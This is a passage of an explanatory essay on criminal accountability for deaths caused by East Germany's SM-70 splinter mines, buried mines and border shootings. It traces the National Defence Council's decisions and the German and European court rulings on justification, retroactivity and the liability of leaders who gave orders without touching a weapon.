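# Criminal accountability for deaths caused by automatic devices: the East German border trials and AI

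## What were the border devices, and who decided to use them?

The inner German border separated the German Democratic Republic (GDR, or East Germany) from the Federal Republic of Germany (West Germany). From August 1961 until late 1989, the East German government used fences, armed guards and buried mines to stop its own citizens from crossing it. In 1970 it added a mine that hung on the fence and went off when someone strained a wire. Many fugitives died. After German reunification in 1990, prosecutors charged people at every level of this system: the politicians and generals who approved it, the commanders who passed on the orders, the guards who fired, and a few of the technicians who developed and maintained the devices. Their trials dealt with the question of who is criminally liable when a device kills someone and no human chose the victim. Artificial intelligence has raised that question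 again.

A detailed account of the decisions comes from the appeal in one of these cases, which the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, or BGH), Germany's highest criminal court, decided on 26 July 1994. The appeal concerned three former members of the National Defence Council, the body that directed East Germany's defence and security: Heinz Kessler, for years the army's chief of staff and later defence minister; Fritz Streletz, the Council's secretary; and Hans Albrecht, a regional party leader. The BGH (1994) relied on the facts that the Berlin Regional Court had found at the trial, without hearing the evidence again. Several of those findings rested on the Council's own minutes.

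### The closed border

Between the start of 1949 and the middle of 1961, about 2.5 million Germans left East Germany for the West. When the numbers jumped in 1961, the government consulted the Soviet Union and its other allies and decided, on 12 August, to close the border. Early the next morning its forces sealed the line between East and West Berlin with barbed wire and barricades, which they later replaced with the Wall. They also strengthened the barriers along the long, mostly rural border between the two states. The BGH found that until 1989, citizens below pension age and without political privileges could leave legally only for a few urgent family matters, and that people who applied anyway often lost their job or their university place.

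East Germany began mining its western border within months of closing it in August 1961. According to the entry for 28 August in the *Protokolle und Tagesordnungen des Nationalen Verteidigungsrates der DDR*, an archival guide to the Council's sessions, the border already had a 10-metre control strip, a 500-metre protective strip and a 5-kilometre restricted zone. On 29 November the Council resolved to add road blocks, watchtowers and mines. The BGH (2005), in a later case about the killing of a man who had taken devices down from the fence, also dated the first minefields to the autumn of 1961. The border troops laid no mines around West Berlin, where they relied on the Wall and on gunfire.

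These first mines lay in the ground and exploded under a person's foot. On 8 April 1971 an 18-year-old stepped on one, and it tore off his left foot. He still reached West Germany, where he died on 4 May after several operations.

### The SM-70

The government wanted a more effective barrier, so in 1970 the border troops began to mount the SM-70 (*Splittermine*, or splinter mine) at single points, and from early 1972 they installed it systematically. German courts also call it a *Selbstschussanlage*, an automatic firing device. It hung on the East German side of the metal fence. When someone put strain on one of the wires stretched there, it exploded and threw about 90 sharp-edged pieces of metal in a widening cone parallel to the fence, where a climber would be. According to the BGH's findings in the 2005 case, the splinters had enough energy to ensure a severe wound and could kill.

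This device caused four of the seven deaths in the 1994 case. In January 1973 a 29-year-old set one off, reached the West with many splinters in his body and died in hospital the next day. On 14 July 1974 a 25-year-old set off three. Guards arrived 20 minutes later, dragged him by the legs away from the border and loaded him onto a truck, which stood still for about another 20 minutes. He reached a hospital just under two hours after the explosions and died the following day. A 28-year-old injured in April 1980 died almost five weeks later. In March 1984 guards recovered a 20-year-old from the fence, and the doctor they called confirmed his death.

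Nobody chose any of these four people as a target. The border troops chose where the devices hung, and officers could switch them off when they needed to. The story of how the outside world learned about the SM-70 provides good evidence that they did so at least once.

For years the East German government denied that such devices existed. Michael Gartenschläger set out to prove otherwise. Sentenced to life at 17, he had served almost ten years in East German prisons before the West German government bought his freedom in 1971. Twice in April 1976 he crept up to the fence at night, took down an SM-70 and carried it back to the West, where he showed his finds to the authorities and two magazines. This acutely embarrassed the GDR, which had just taken part in the Helsinki conference on security in Europe and was seeking international recognition. Erich Mielke, the minister for state security,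 ordered his subordinates to prevent further thefts by any means and to kill Gartenschläger if they could not arrest him. On the night of 30 April a special company of the ministry lay in ambush at the same bend in the fence and shot him dead. The splinter mines could not distinguish a fugitive from a guard, so guards were safe near them only if someone switched them off. The BGH noted that the East Germans had done this along that stretch to protect their own men.

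One state-owned factory, the VEB Chemiewerk Kapen near Dessau, made the SM-70. In 1984 the secret police (the Stasi, Mielke's ministry) described it as the sole manufacturer of explosives and barrier devices for the western border, according to the archive's commentary on the Stasi Mediathek's *Auskunftsbericht über geplante Maßnahmen zur inneren bzw. abwehrmäßigen Sicherung*. To guard against espionage and sabotage, the Stasi kept a network of informers in the plant and an officer on special assignment. The plant had repeated accidents, some of them fatal. Its customer was the defence ministry, and the drawings in the Stasi Mediathek's *Anschauungsskizzen zu Aufbau und Funktionsweise der Splittermine SM-70*, dated April 1974, were part of the military terms on which the ministry would accept delivery. Civilians were therefore also involved in the events that led to deaths at the fence, and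 a few of the technicians later stood trial.

It is much less clear who designed the device. Neither the two BGH judgments nor the Stasi archive's commentaries name a designer. Popular accounts trace the idea to plans that an SS officer supposedly drew up in 1942 for automatic weapons on concentration camp fences, and say the plans reached East Germany through the Soviet Union. Nothing in the judgments or commentaries supports this story. It may be true, but it should count as unconfirmed until someone produces an archival source.

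### From the Council to the fence

The ruling Socialist Unity Party (SED) set policy in East Germany, although parliament was formally the highest organ of the state. The party's leaders sat on the National Defence Council, which helped to organise the country's defence on parliament's behalf. Erich Honecker became head of both the party and the Council in 1971. The other members, 14 in all that year, included the head of government, the defence minister, the top generals and the party secretaries of some of the border districts.

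Each year the defence minister issued an "annual order" to the border troops. Everything the troops did at the border, whether mounting SM-70s, laying earth mines or shooting at people, was based on one of these orders. The minister could issue an annual order only on the basis of earlier Council resolutions, which the BGH called a necessary precondition. Without the Council's vote, there would have been no valid order and the devices would not have been installed on the fence.

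The Council voted for the SM-70 repeatedly. On 14 July 1972 the defence minister reported on the border and proposed metal fences that could carry splinter mines, and clear lines of sight and fire. On 3 May 1974 Lieutenant General Peter of the border troops reported that the SM-70 barrier was ready for use, and the Council agreed in full. On 18 November 1976 it told the minister to continue construction. By 30 September 1977 the border had 870 kilometres of fence, 271 kilometres of SM-70 and another 271 kilometres of earth mines, which according to the *Protokolle und Tagesordnungen des Nationalen Verteidigungsrates der DDR* amounted to 85% of the planned work. A report to the Council's session that day called the SM-70 the most effective barrier. Kessler and Streletz attended all four sessions, and Albrecht missed only the last.

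The order to shoot was passed down the same route. In September 1962 the Council approved a report that called for border violators to be treated as enemies in every case and, "if necessary, destroyed". The annual orders of 1969, 1971, 1973 and 1975 told the troops, in slightly varying words, to arrest fugitives or destroy them. In effect, guards had to prevent every escape by any means, and accept the fugitive's death if nothing else would stop him. Their superiors told them that a successful escape would have "consequences" for the soldiers on duty. The guards carried Kalashnikov rifles, which were inaccurate in continuous fire from a standing position, so an order to stop a running person with one was often an order to risk killing him. Guards received praise after a killing. When two of them fired long bursts at a 20-year-old on a ladder at the Berlin Wall in December 1984, their superiors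 commended them and complained only about how much ammunition they had used.

The Council session of May 1974 shows most clearly how a leader's remarks became practice at the border. It is the only session whose minutes include what individual members said. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Einwandfreies Schussfeld gewährleisten* includes an extract listing Honecker's points. He wanted a perfect field of fire everywhere, the ruthless use of firearms against anyone trying to break through, and commendations for comrades who had used them successfully. He also wanted the installations built without damaging East Germany's reputation. The defence minister, Heinz Hoffmann, was ill that day. He later went through the minutes with Streletz to check whether the session called for a new annual order, and they agreed that it did not, because nothing was changing.

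From October 1976 the annual orders left out the word "destroy", and in 1982 East Germany passed a Border Act with rules on the use of firearms. The BGH found that the Council's members did not intend either change to alter anything at the border, and the soldiers went on receiving the same instructions. The written rules are therefore a poor guide to what happened there, and the courts looked at actual practice.

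### What the leaders knew

On 4 December 1971, before the systematic installation began, the senior officials of the defence ministry, including Kessler and Streletz, met to discuss the SM-70. According to the paper presented at the meeting, the device's splinters had enough energy to incapacitate, with certainty, anyone who tried to get through the barrier. The paper also reported that 75% of the game animals hit in tests had suffered fatal injuries.

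This figure establishes that the men in the room had a numerical warning that the device killed more often than it wounded. It cannot show how many fugitives would die, because the animals were not people and the judgment does not give their number or species or the distance at which the splinters struck them. The minister himself pointed out the device's lethal effect, and Kessler responded by asking whether it could be filled with hard-rubber balls instead. Honecker then decided to keep to the planned version, and in July 1972 the Council passed a resolution to the same effect.

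Kessler's question about rubber balls suggests that he would have preferred a device that stopped people without killing them, which a court might count in his favour at sentencing. But it also counts against him on guilt, because asking for a less deadly filling shows that he understood the existing one was deadly. The BGH reported the episode as evidence that the defendants knew the effect of the mines. The episode also shows that Kessler raised a milder alternative before any systematic installation, and that Honecker turned it down.

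Albrecht joined the Council only in 1972, and the judgment does not place him at the December meeting. But when a fugitive was injured, the border troops reported it to Honecker, to the minister and some of his deputies, and to the party's first secretary in the district concerned, a post Albrecht held in one of the border districts. The minister also briefed the whole Council on these incidents in his regular reports. The people who voted on the next extension of the barrier had therefore been told of the deaths.

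The state hid these deaths from almost everyone else. Guards had to recover the wounded without outsiders noticing, which delayed medical treatment that might have helped. Hospital doctors did not learn what had caused the injuries, and death certificates gave no cause of death. When the Stasi investigated an incident, its first aim was to find out how the fugitive had got so far.

### The decision to dismantle

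The end of the devices began on 1 July 1983, when the defence minister proposed that the Council modernise the ageing minefields and gradually move the SM-70s from the front fence to positions further inside East Germany. The front fence stood only 30 to 50 metres from the actual border. He argued that this made it easy to attack from the West, and that fugitives who set off a mine could still cross, even if wounded, and escape arrest. The passage the judges quoted ends with his point that the enemy could watch and document the recovery of injured and dead people.

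Honecker went further than his minister. He spoke of averting political damage and giving the enemy fewer opportunities for agitation against the GDR, and said that the border installations should be developed until the country could do without mines. The Council approved the proposal subject to his remarks. The arguments reported in the judgment concern security and reputation, not the lives of the people who touched the wires.

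Honecker announced the decision on 5 October 1983. According to Chronik der Mauer, an online chronicle of the Berlin Wall, the announcement covered some 60,000 devices, and the last of them were gone by the end of 1984. The chronicle gives a different reason for the decision. A United Nations convention on certain conventional weapons was due to take effect for East Germany on 2 December 1983, and one of its protocols forbids the use of mines and booby-traps against civilians in all circumstances. Both explanations can be true, since a government worried about its reputation has reason not to breach a treaty it has just joined. The BGH quoted only part of the minister's reasons, so the convention's absence from that passage is weak evidence that it played no role.

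The border troops had also cleared the earth mines by 1 July 1985. The BGH found that the government rebuilt the installations so that it could do without both kinds of mine, and that both were gone by that date. This contradicts some popular accounts, which say that East Germany replaced the SM-70s with more buried mines and left those in the ground until 1990. Chronik der Mauer gives the same date as the court for the landmines, and in January 1985 the Council was still calling for modern installations that would make mines unnecessary, which fits the court's version.

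The devices stayed dangerous while they were being removed. The 20-year-old who died in March 1984 set off his SM-70 almost nine months after the Council's vote and more than five months after Honecker's announcement. Shootings continued for longer, and a guard killed a 22-year-old at the Berlin Wall on the night of 5 February 1989. About two months later Honecker lifted the order to shoot in a conversation with Egon Krenz, the party's secretary for security. The government had always maintained that order through formal resolutions and written orders, but Honecker ended it orally. A record in the Stasi Mediathek shows that Krenz informed Streletz on 2 April and Streletz told the commanders.

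### The legal terms

German law has two main offences for deliberate killing. The basic one is *Totschlag*, or intentional homicide. It becomes murder (*Mord*) only if one of several aggravating features is present, such as treachery towards an unsuspecting victim. For either offence, a court must determine each defendant's role and state of mind.

A perpetrator commits the crime as his own, either with his own hands, jointly with others, or through another person, which lawyers call indirect perpetration. An instigator causes someone else to decide on the crime and faces the same range of punishment as the perpetrator. An accessory helps with someone else's crime and is punished less. The minimum sentence for intentional homicide is five years, but the Berlin Regional Court had given Albrecht three and a half because it considered him only an accessory. The BGH held that all three Council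 members were perpetrators, although none of them had touched a weapon.

German law counts a killing as intentional if the person wanted the death, but also if he foresaw it as possible and accepted it, which is called conditional intent. A negligent person fails to take the care he should have taken, and either does not see the danger or sees it and trusts that nothing will happen. Negligent killing is a separate and much less serious offence. Many cases therefore depend on whether the defendant accepted that someone might die or trusted that nobody would, which is often hard to establish because it depends on what he was thinking. Here the documents made it easier. Someone who has read that three quarters of the animals hit in trials had fatal wounds, and who then votes to hang the device on 271 kilometres of fence, can hardly say that he trusted in a harmless outcome. When the BGH examined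 the case under East German law, it held that an instigator need not know the place, time or victim of each killing, as long as he knew that fugitives could die because of the measures he had set in motion.

Criminal law also separates acts from omissions. Voting for a resolution, mounting a mine and firing a rifle are acts. Leaving a mine switched on or a wounded man without a doctor is an omission. An omission makes a person guilty of the resulting harm only if he had a legal duty to prevent it. In its 1994 judgment, the BGH gave the example of a mayor whose conviction for intentional water pollution it had earlier upheld. He had failed in his duty to stop property owners from discharging untreated sewage into the drains.

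An automatic device responds to a fixed trigger, so anyone who knows the trigger knows what will set it off. An autonomous device selects its action by a process that its users cannot fully predict. The SM-70 was automatic because strain on its wire made it explode. The people who installed it did not know who would come or when, but they knew what would happen to anyone who set it off, and that no one would consider the individual case first. The Border Act of 1982 required a guard to assess whether shooting was proportionate before he fired, and the Berlin Regional Court pointed out that no such assessment takes place with a mine.

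## Were the killings crimes when they were committed?

Defendants of every rank in the border trials could argue that killing a fugitive at the border was not a crime in East Germany. The state had ordered and rewarded it, and no East German prosecutor had ever brought a case against a guard who fired. If they were right, the courts had to acquit them, because Article 103 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, allows punishment only for an act that was already punishable by law when the person committed it. This ban on retroactive punishment protects all defendants, including unpopular ones.

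### Which country's law applied

The Unification Treaty of 31 August 1990 required courts to apply East German law to acts that East German citizens had committed in East Germany, unless West German law was milder.

In practice, the judges first asked whether the defendant was guilty under East German law. If he was, they sentenced him under whichever code, East or West German, was more lenient. The Berlin Regional Court found Kessler and Streletz guilty of incitement to murder under the East German code, an offense that carried ten years to life. The West German penalty for intentional homicide was lower, so the court sentenced them under the West German code. The BGH later reclassified the two men as indirect perpetrators but followed the same two steps. West German law applied directly to only one of the seven deaths in their case, that of a man who died in a West German hospital in January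 1973.

Many of the killings were decades old, but time limits did not prevent the prosecutions. In a case about a death in 1962, the BGH (1995) held that the limitation period was suspended while the ruling party governed, because East Germany never punished guards for shooting people to prevent a crossing.

East Germany's criminal code punished intentional killing severely. The dispute was about justification, a legal ground that makes an otherwise criminal act lawful, as self-defence does.

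### The justifications

The legal basis for shooting changed, and the defence relied on whichever rule was in force at the time of the killing. In June 1962, when two guards fired at a 17-year-old who was swimming down the Spree towards West Berlin, no East German statute covered gunfire at the border. The guards had only an instruction, issued by the interior minister that March, to use firearms to arrest people who kept going after a warning shot and could not be stopped otherwise. The Regional Court thought a mere order could not justify a killing, because the 1949 constitution allowed only a statute to restrict the right to emigrate. The BGH disagreed, saying that the Regional Court had judged East Germany by a Western model and that East German officials may well have considered the minister's order sufficient. It also accepted that, as the guards' superiors explained the order, killing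 a swimmer and recovering his body counted as a kind of "arrest".

From 1968 the People's Police Act regulated the use of firearms by soldiers as well as police. The Border Act replaced it on 1 May 1982. Section 27 permitted shooting to prevent an act that appeared in the circumstances to be a "serious crime". Crossing the border illegally was normally a lesser offence with a maximum of two years in prison, but it became serious if, for example, the fugitive used dangerous methods or acted with others. East Germany's Supreme Court and chief prosecutor agreed in 1980, and again in 1988, that climbing aids were a dangerous method, so an unarmed man crossing with a ladder was committing a serious crime and the guards could shoot him.

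According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001), a separate written service instruction of 1 February 1967 required the troops to lay mines in close formation to halt border violators and bring about their "arrest or annihilation".

The defence's broadest claim was that a state's law is what its officials actually do. It argued that, whatever the statutes said about sparing life, everyone in the chain of command understood that escapes had to fail, and no court or prosecutor ever objected.

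### The judgment of November 1992

The BGH first ruled on these arguments on 3 November 1992, in the case of the two guards who had fired at the man on the ladder in December 1984. The trial judges had convicted the guards by reading the Border Act in light of proportionality, the principle that force must not exceed what its purpose can justify. On that reading, the Act allowed single shots at the legs but not the bursts these guards had fired.

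The BGH (1992) rejected that reasoning after looking at how East Germany had applied the Act in practice. Instructors taught recruits that a dead fugitive was better than a successful escape. During state visits and party congresses, the leadership restricted the order to shoot to a few exceptional cases and posted more guards instead, which showed that it could tighten or relax the order for political reasons. The Act required guards to give first aid, yet the ambulance for the dying man came without a doctor, because the people who called it were not allowed to say that anyone was badly hurt.

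The judges then considered the shooting from the guards' point of view. The man needed about five seconds to climb high enough to grasp the top of the Wall. Single shots would have come at least 1.5 seconds apart, while on automatic the rifles fired ten rounds a second. Bursts therefore made more sense for someone whose overriding duty was to stop the escape. The court concluded that the guards' conduct met the Act's requirements as East German officials applied them.

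Because of this concession, the BGH could not convict on the text of the statute alone. It had to explain why a German court in 1992 could disregard a justification that had existed in practice in 1984, and it gave two explanations.

The first argument came from Gustav Radbruch, a German law professor who had lived through the Nazi period. In 1946 he argued that judges should normally apply even unjust statutes, because legal certainty has a value of its own, but that a statute must give way when its conflict with justice becomes intolerable. After the war, German courts used this Radbruch formula against people who had carried out Nazi decrees. The BGH borrowed it cautiously, writing that the border killings could not be equated with Nazi mass murder. It held that a justification could be set aside only if the violation was so grave that it offended convictions about human worth common to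 all peoples, and that a clash with West German public policy was not enough.

The formula is vague on its own, since people disagree about what is intolerable. The BGH therefore tied it to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty that East Germany ratified in 1974 and was bound by from 1976. Article 12 gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own, with only limited exceptions. Article 6 forbids the state to take life arbitrarily. East Germany had never written the treaty into its domestic law, but the judges cited an East Berlin textbook on international law, which taught that a state cannot escape its obligations by pointing to its own legal system.

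The court accepted that the right to leave was not absolute. It acknowledged that other countries restricted emigration too, and that the drafters of West Germany's constitution had declined to make leaving a separate basic right, partly for fear that too many people of working age would go. The East German border was different because the state both refused almost everyone permission to leave, without giving reasons, and killed people who tried to go anyway. Many of them had relatives on the other side. The judges considered the shootings arbitrary, especially when they also served to deter others.

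Three of the seven victims in the Council case died before the Covenant took effect, two of them from injuries caused by SM-70s. For such early killings, the BGH (1994) relied on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 in a separate judgment issued on the same day as the Council judgment. The Declaration is not a treaty, but the court treated it as spelling out the human rights to which the United Nations Charter refers. This is a weaker basis than a treaty the state had signed, so convictions for earlier deaths depend more on Radbruch's idea.

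The BGH's other explanation relied only on East German law. East Germany's constitution declared the person and liberty of every citizen inviolable, allowed restrictions only where they were lawful and unavoidable, and ranked above ordinary statutes. The Border Act classed gunfire as the most extreme form of force and required guards to spare life where possible. A judge could therefore have read section 27 as permitting a guard to fire at an unarmed fugitive, but not with even conditional intent to kill him. On that reading, the killings were already crimes in East Germany, so punishing them later was not retroactive.

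The second explanation is more attractive because it holds a defendant only to his own country's law. But nobody in authority in East Germany is known to have read the law that way. The BGH replied that, unlike the Nazi state, East Germany had no doctrine that the will of those in power was law. Its statutes claimed to bind the government too. The judges also quoted the minister who presented the Border Act to parliament in 1982 as saying that its rules on firearms went no further than those of other states.

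### Mines and the weighing of proportionality

When the Berlin Regional Court tried the Council members in 1993, it identified a further problem for the defence in cases about the SM-70 and the earth mines. The court held that sections 26 and 27 of the Border Act exhaustively regulated the use of dangerous means against offenders. These sections therefore covered mines, though East German lawyers might have argued that mines fell outside the firearms rules because they were border installations, which another section mentioned. Section 27 required an assessment of proportionality, which a mine cannot make, so the Act could not justify using mines against fugitives.

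Section 27 allowed a guard to use his gun only if physical force had failed or had no prospect of success, and only after shooting at objects or animals had not worked. In principle he had to call out or fire a warning shot. He was not to shoot at anyone who looked like a child, or where third parties might be in danger, and he was to avoid shooting at women and juveniles if he could. Each rule depends on someone seeing the person on the fence and being able to decide not to fire, which nobody can do when a wire triggers an SM-70.

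The Act's test was how an offence appeared "in the circumstances", and the Council could not know in advance the circumstances of a particular night or who would come. This answers the possible defence that the Council had already done the weighing when it decided where to hang the devices and judged that only people committing a serious crime would reach them. In the autumn of 1981, two men wandered into an East German minefield from the western side. One was very drunk and the other suffered from a paranoid psychosis, and each lost a foot. Neither was trying to escape. The BGH (2001) held that East German law, correctly read, did not justify these injuries either.

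The trial court's point has two limits. First, it rests on a statute from 1982, and four of the five people killed by mines in the Council case died earlier. (The People's Police Act contained similar conditions about warnings and children, but the reported reasoning concerns the Border Act.) Second, it answers the argument from the text but not the argument from practice, because the leadership had treated section 27 as covering deaths from mines as well as from bullets. The courts therefore needed the general reasoning of 1992 for the earlier deaths and to answer the argument from practice. In the Council case, the BGH extended that reasoning to mines in one short sentence, saying that nothing different applied to them.

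Later judgments treated the devices as worse than the shootings. In 2001 the BGH held that the reasoning applied with particular force to splinter mines, which it called "blind" killing machines whose use no one could control, and it called their use a blatant violation of human rights. This seems right, because a guard under a brutal order could still aim at the legs or fire wide, as some did, but no one could limit the harm from an SM-70 once a person had touched the wire.

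### The objection of retroactivity and the ruling of 1996

Several prominent legal scholars, including Günther Jakobs and Gerald Grünwald, had already argued that a court may not ignore a justification that officials recognised at the time, even if it conflicted with higher principles. They reasoned that retroactively removing a defence has the same effect on the defendant as retroactively creating a crime. The BGH had strengthened their case by finding that East German practice did treat the shots as justified. On this view, judges in 1992 created the reading of the Border Act that respected human rights, and no East German citizen could have found it in any court decision, textbook or order.

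Albrecht, Kessler, Streletz and a former guard took this objection to the Federal Constitutional Court. The court dismissed all four complaints on 24 October 1996, unanimously according to its press release, *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints lodged by former members of the National Defence Council* (1996). The European Court of Human Rights later reproduced the court's reasoning at length in English. Unlike the BGH's reasoning, it did not rest on the claim that East German law, properly read, had always prohibited these killings. The judges accepted that the ban on retroactive punishment is absolute and normally protects people who relied on a justification, and then considered why the ban is absolute.

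The judges reasoned that citizens may place special trust in criminal law when a democratic legislature bound by basic rights has made it. That basis for trust is missing when a state defines killing as a serious crime in its statutes but requires and encourages it through orders that go beyond the written law, in grave breach of internationally recognised human rights. The ban on retroactive punishment therefore did not protect people who relied on such a system to justify killing. The ban still applied in every other respect, and the prosecutions satisfied it because the East German code already punished intentional killing.

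With this reasoning, the court acknowledged more openly than the BGH had in its second explanation that the courts were restricting the ban on retroactive punishment. But it also made an exception to a rule that is valuable because it has no exceptions. The court tried to limit the exception to a wholly exceptional situation and to justifications, which, unlike offences, can arise from custom and case law without a statute. Critics can fairly reply that a future court might also consider its own situation exceptional.

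### Foreseeability in Strasbourg

Kessler and Streletz then took their cases to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which hears complaints against states under the European Convention on Human Rights. Krenz, who joined the Council only in 1983 and was convicted in Germany only over shootings, did the same. Article 7 of the Convention also bans retroactive punishment, and the court applies it by asking whether the law was accessible and the punishment foreseeable. The three men argued that nobody in their position could have foreseen that another state would reinterpret East German law and prosecute them.

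On 22 March 2001 a Grand Chamber of 17 judges at the European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected the complaint. The court found that the convictions were based on the written law, including the constitution and the rules on sparing life. It held that orders emptying these statutes of their substance did not count as "law". It singled out mines and automatic firing systems for their "automatic and indiscriminate effect".

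Its answer on foreseeability depended on who the applicants were. They had largely created the gap between East Germany's statutes and its practice. They had published the rules on proportionality in the official gazette and overridden them with secret orders, so they could hardly claim that the published rules had surprised them. They also knew of criticism from abroad. In July 1984 the British member of the UN Human Rights Committee, speaking about the automatic weapons at the border, had said that killing someone for trying to cross was a summary execution without trial. In the early 1980s more than fifty people had complained to another UN body that East Germany refused to let them leave. The government let some of them go, which brought the number below fifty and spared it a censure.

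Secrecy is also the best reply to the claim that East Germany's practice was its real law, because the government described its law one way in public and secretly ordered the opposite. In 1984 its representative told the Human Rights Committee that guards fired only in extreme cases, when nothing else would prevent a crime, and gave violence as the example. The narrow reading of the law that the BGH adopted in 1992 was close to this public account.

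Parts of the judgment are less convincing. The court said none of the escapes was a "serious crime" under East German law, although the code listed crossings "committed jointly with others" as serious and two of the young men had gone to the Wall together in February 1989. It also relied on an article of the East German code under which nobody could plead a statute or an order to excuse a violation of human rights. The BGH had refused to use that article in 1992, because it inferred from the article's place in the code that it covered only a specific group of offences, such as war crimes. Judge Loucaides, who agreed with the result, criticised the majority for combining duties that international law imposed on the state with a domestic rule on individual guilt. He would have classed the killings as crimes against humanity, for which international law holds individuals directly responsible.

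The foreseeability argument is much stronger against a member of the Council than against a twenty-year-old conscript who had learned the law from his instructors. The Grand Chamber heard a guard's complaint, *K.-H.W. v. Germany*, alongside this one.

### Victors' justice

The last objection is that the winning state judged the losing one. West Germany absorbed East Germany, and West German law and courts then condemned East German leaders and soldiers. *Der verlorene Charme des Rechtsstaates* (Schöneburg, 2002) describes the trials in these terms. It draws on Michel Foucault, the French philosopher who studied how institutions conceal the power they exercise, and warns readers not to let the moral rhetoric of criminal law cloud their view. This objection does not depend on any error in the judgments, because even well-reasoned convictions can serve to discredit a rival state, and the winner's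 own officials did not face the same scrutiny.

The facts partly support this view. The BGH acknowledged that ordinary guards had come before the courts earlier than officials with far more insight and responsibility, and it treated this as a reason for mild sentences. It also noted, with some discomfort, that a legal commentary had read West Germany's own rules as letting soldiers shoot with conditional intent to kill.

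But East Germans also called for trials. In the summer of 1990 their newly elected parliament urged the German legislature to ensure that the old regime's injustices were prosecuted. *Recht und Gerechtigkeit*, from the civil-liberties association Humanistische Union, points out that many of the cases grew out of investigations by East German prosecutors and complaints from East German citizens after the fall of the Wall. German prosecutors are also legally required to pursue suspected crimes. The European Court of Human Rights thought it reasonable to suppose that a democratic East Germany would have prosecuted the same men even without reunification. No one can test that, and a separate state might have preferred an amnesty.

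## How did courts convict leaders who never touched a weapon?

Kessler, Streletz and Albrecht voted at meetings, while other people hung the devices on the fence, laid the mines and fired the rifles. The judges rejected every justification for the killings but still had to decide what crime a committee vote can amount to. The Berlin Regional Court and the BGH gave different answers, and the BGH's answer became the basis for the later cases against East German politicians.

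Honecker, who had chaired the Council, never received a verdict. Graupner (2004), in *Court Issues Sentence in Berlin Wall Shootings*, dates the start of the cases against senior officials to Honecker's trial in 1992. The proceedings ended early because he was gravely ill, and he died in Chile in 1994. The remaining defendants could therefore argue that he had made the real decisions.

### The Berlin court and the off-switch

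On 16 September 1993 the Berlin Regional Court convicted Kessler and Streletz of instigating intentional homicide and Albrecht of aiding it. The case covered seven deaths: one from an earth mine, four from SM-70s and two from gunfire at the Berlin Wall. The court held each man responsible only for deaths after he joined the Council. It therefore did not hold Albrecht, who joined in 1972, responsible for the death of the 18-year-old who stepped on a mine in April 1971.

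Under East German law, the judges could convict the leaders only of instigation. The code recognised indirect perpetration only if the person who carried out the act was not responsible for it, and the soldiers were responsible. East German courts accepted joint perpetration only if each participant had personally carried out at least one element of the crime, which the leaders had not done. An accessory had to help someone who had already decided to act, but the soldiers formed their intention because of the orders. The BGH later agreed with this analysis.

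West German law gave the judges more latitude, because its code also treats anyone who commits a crime "through another" as a perpetrator. They considered a theory that the law professor Claus Roxin had proposed in 1963 with Nazi crimes in mind. Under this theory, a leader who commands an organised apparatus controls the killings its members carry out and is a perpetrator of them.

The Berlin court rejected the theory for two reasons. It did not think East Germany was a totalitarian state comparable to Hitler's dictatorship, and it thought the Council members had lacked control over the act (*Tatherrschaft*) because the guard made the final decision whether and how to shoot. The judges extended this reasoning to the mines, because border troop officers could have switched them off "when needed".

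Under the argument about the switch, control belongs to the last person who could have prevented the death. If that is right, leaders can reduce their own guilt by giving subordinates chances to intervene, whether or not anyone uses them.

The judges then distinguished Albrecht from Kessler and Streletz. They thought that membership of the Council alone did not make someone an instigator, given how far Honecker and the party dominated it. Kessler and Streletz had also put the resolutions into practice in their military posts. Albrecht had no such post and had played no prominent part in the meetings, so he had only helped Honecker to instigate.

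### Why a guilty guard normally stands in the way

Indirect perpetration usually involves committing a crime through someone who does not understand what they are doing. If a man swaps a patient's medicine for poison and an unsuspecting nurse injects it, he has killed the patient through her. If the nurse knows about the poison and injects it anyway, she has decided to kill, and the man who talked her into it is an instigator.

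Many German scholars treated this as a strict rule, which they called the principle of responsibility. The BGH named Hans-Heinrich Jescheck and Günther Jakobs among the rule's supporters. The law holds the knowing nurse responsible because she made her own decision, so they thought calling her somebody else's tool as well was contradictory. The BGH had already held in 1992 that border guards could be perpetrators themselves, so under the strict rule the leaders behind them could not be indirect perpetrators.

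Scholars who held this view still considered people at the top of a criminal apparatus liable, as joint perpetrators or, in Jakobs's case, possibly as instigators. The prosecution similarly argued in its appeal that the Council members had acted jointly with the guards. Roxin had already objected that joint perpetrators divide up the work under a common plan, while a man at headquarters leaves carrying out the crime entirely to people he has often never met. In his view, belonging to the same organisation did not amount to a common plan.

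The BGH found that the legislature had deliberately left the question open. The commission that reformed the criminal code had disagreed about it, and the words "through another" were a compromise. The court's own precedents did not settle it either. Two earlier judgments defined an indirect perpetrator as someone who acts through a person who is not himself a perpetrator, but neither outcome depended on that definition. In other cases the court had convicted the person in the background without discussing the problem. One case concerned a truthful denunciation that led to an unlawful death sentence, which nobody carried out. In another, the court accepted that the absent leader of violent protests against an airport runway could be a perpetrator.

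The closest precedent was the Cat King case of 1988. Acquaintances had persuaded a man that he must kill a woman to appease a demon called the Cat King, and he attacked her. He knew he was trying to kill her and could have recognised that it was wrong, so he was guilty too, though less so. The BGH still upheld the view that his acquaintances were perpetrators. It asked whether they had controlled the act and wanted to, not whether he was guilty.

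### The test of 1994

On 26 July 1994 the BGH kept the ordinary rule but added an exception. If someone commits a crime without any mistake and with full mental capacity, a person in the background is normally not a perpetrator, especially where the one who acts controls events and means to. The exception applies where the contribution of the person in the background leads "almost automatically" to the crime he seeks.

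Convicting leaders this way requires an organisation with regular procedures. The court mentioned states, businesses, business-like organisations and military chains of command. The border troops clearly qualified, because the soldiers were subordinates in a hierarchy that had fixed their roles in advance.

The leader's own contribution must then set those procedures in motion. Council resolutions did so because the minister could not issue his annual orders without them. "Automatically" here refers to people, not to the SM-70. The organisation supplied the soldiers who mounted the devices, so the Council did not have to find a willing soldier or persuade one who hesitated.

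The leader must also know how the organisation works and use it, in particular the unconditional readiness of the people at the bottom to carry out the crime. The defendants knew that the troops carried out orders based on the Council's resolutions and had received the reports of the dead and injured.

Finally, a leader must want the result as the product of his own action. "Want" is broader here than in ordinary language, because conditional intent is enough. The Council members met this requirement because they had accepted that fugitives might die, even though their aim was to stop escapes and they would have been content if nobody had died. The court added that a leader has the will to control the act if he knows that the subordinate's remaining decision will not prevent the result, because the organisation has already shaped that decision.

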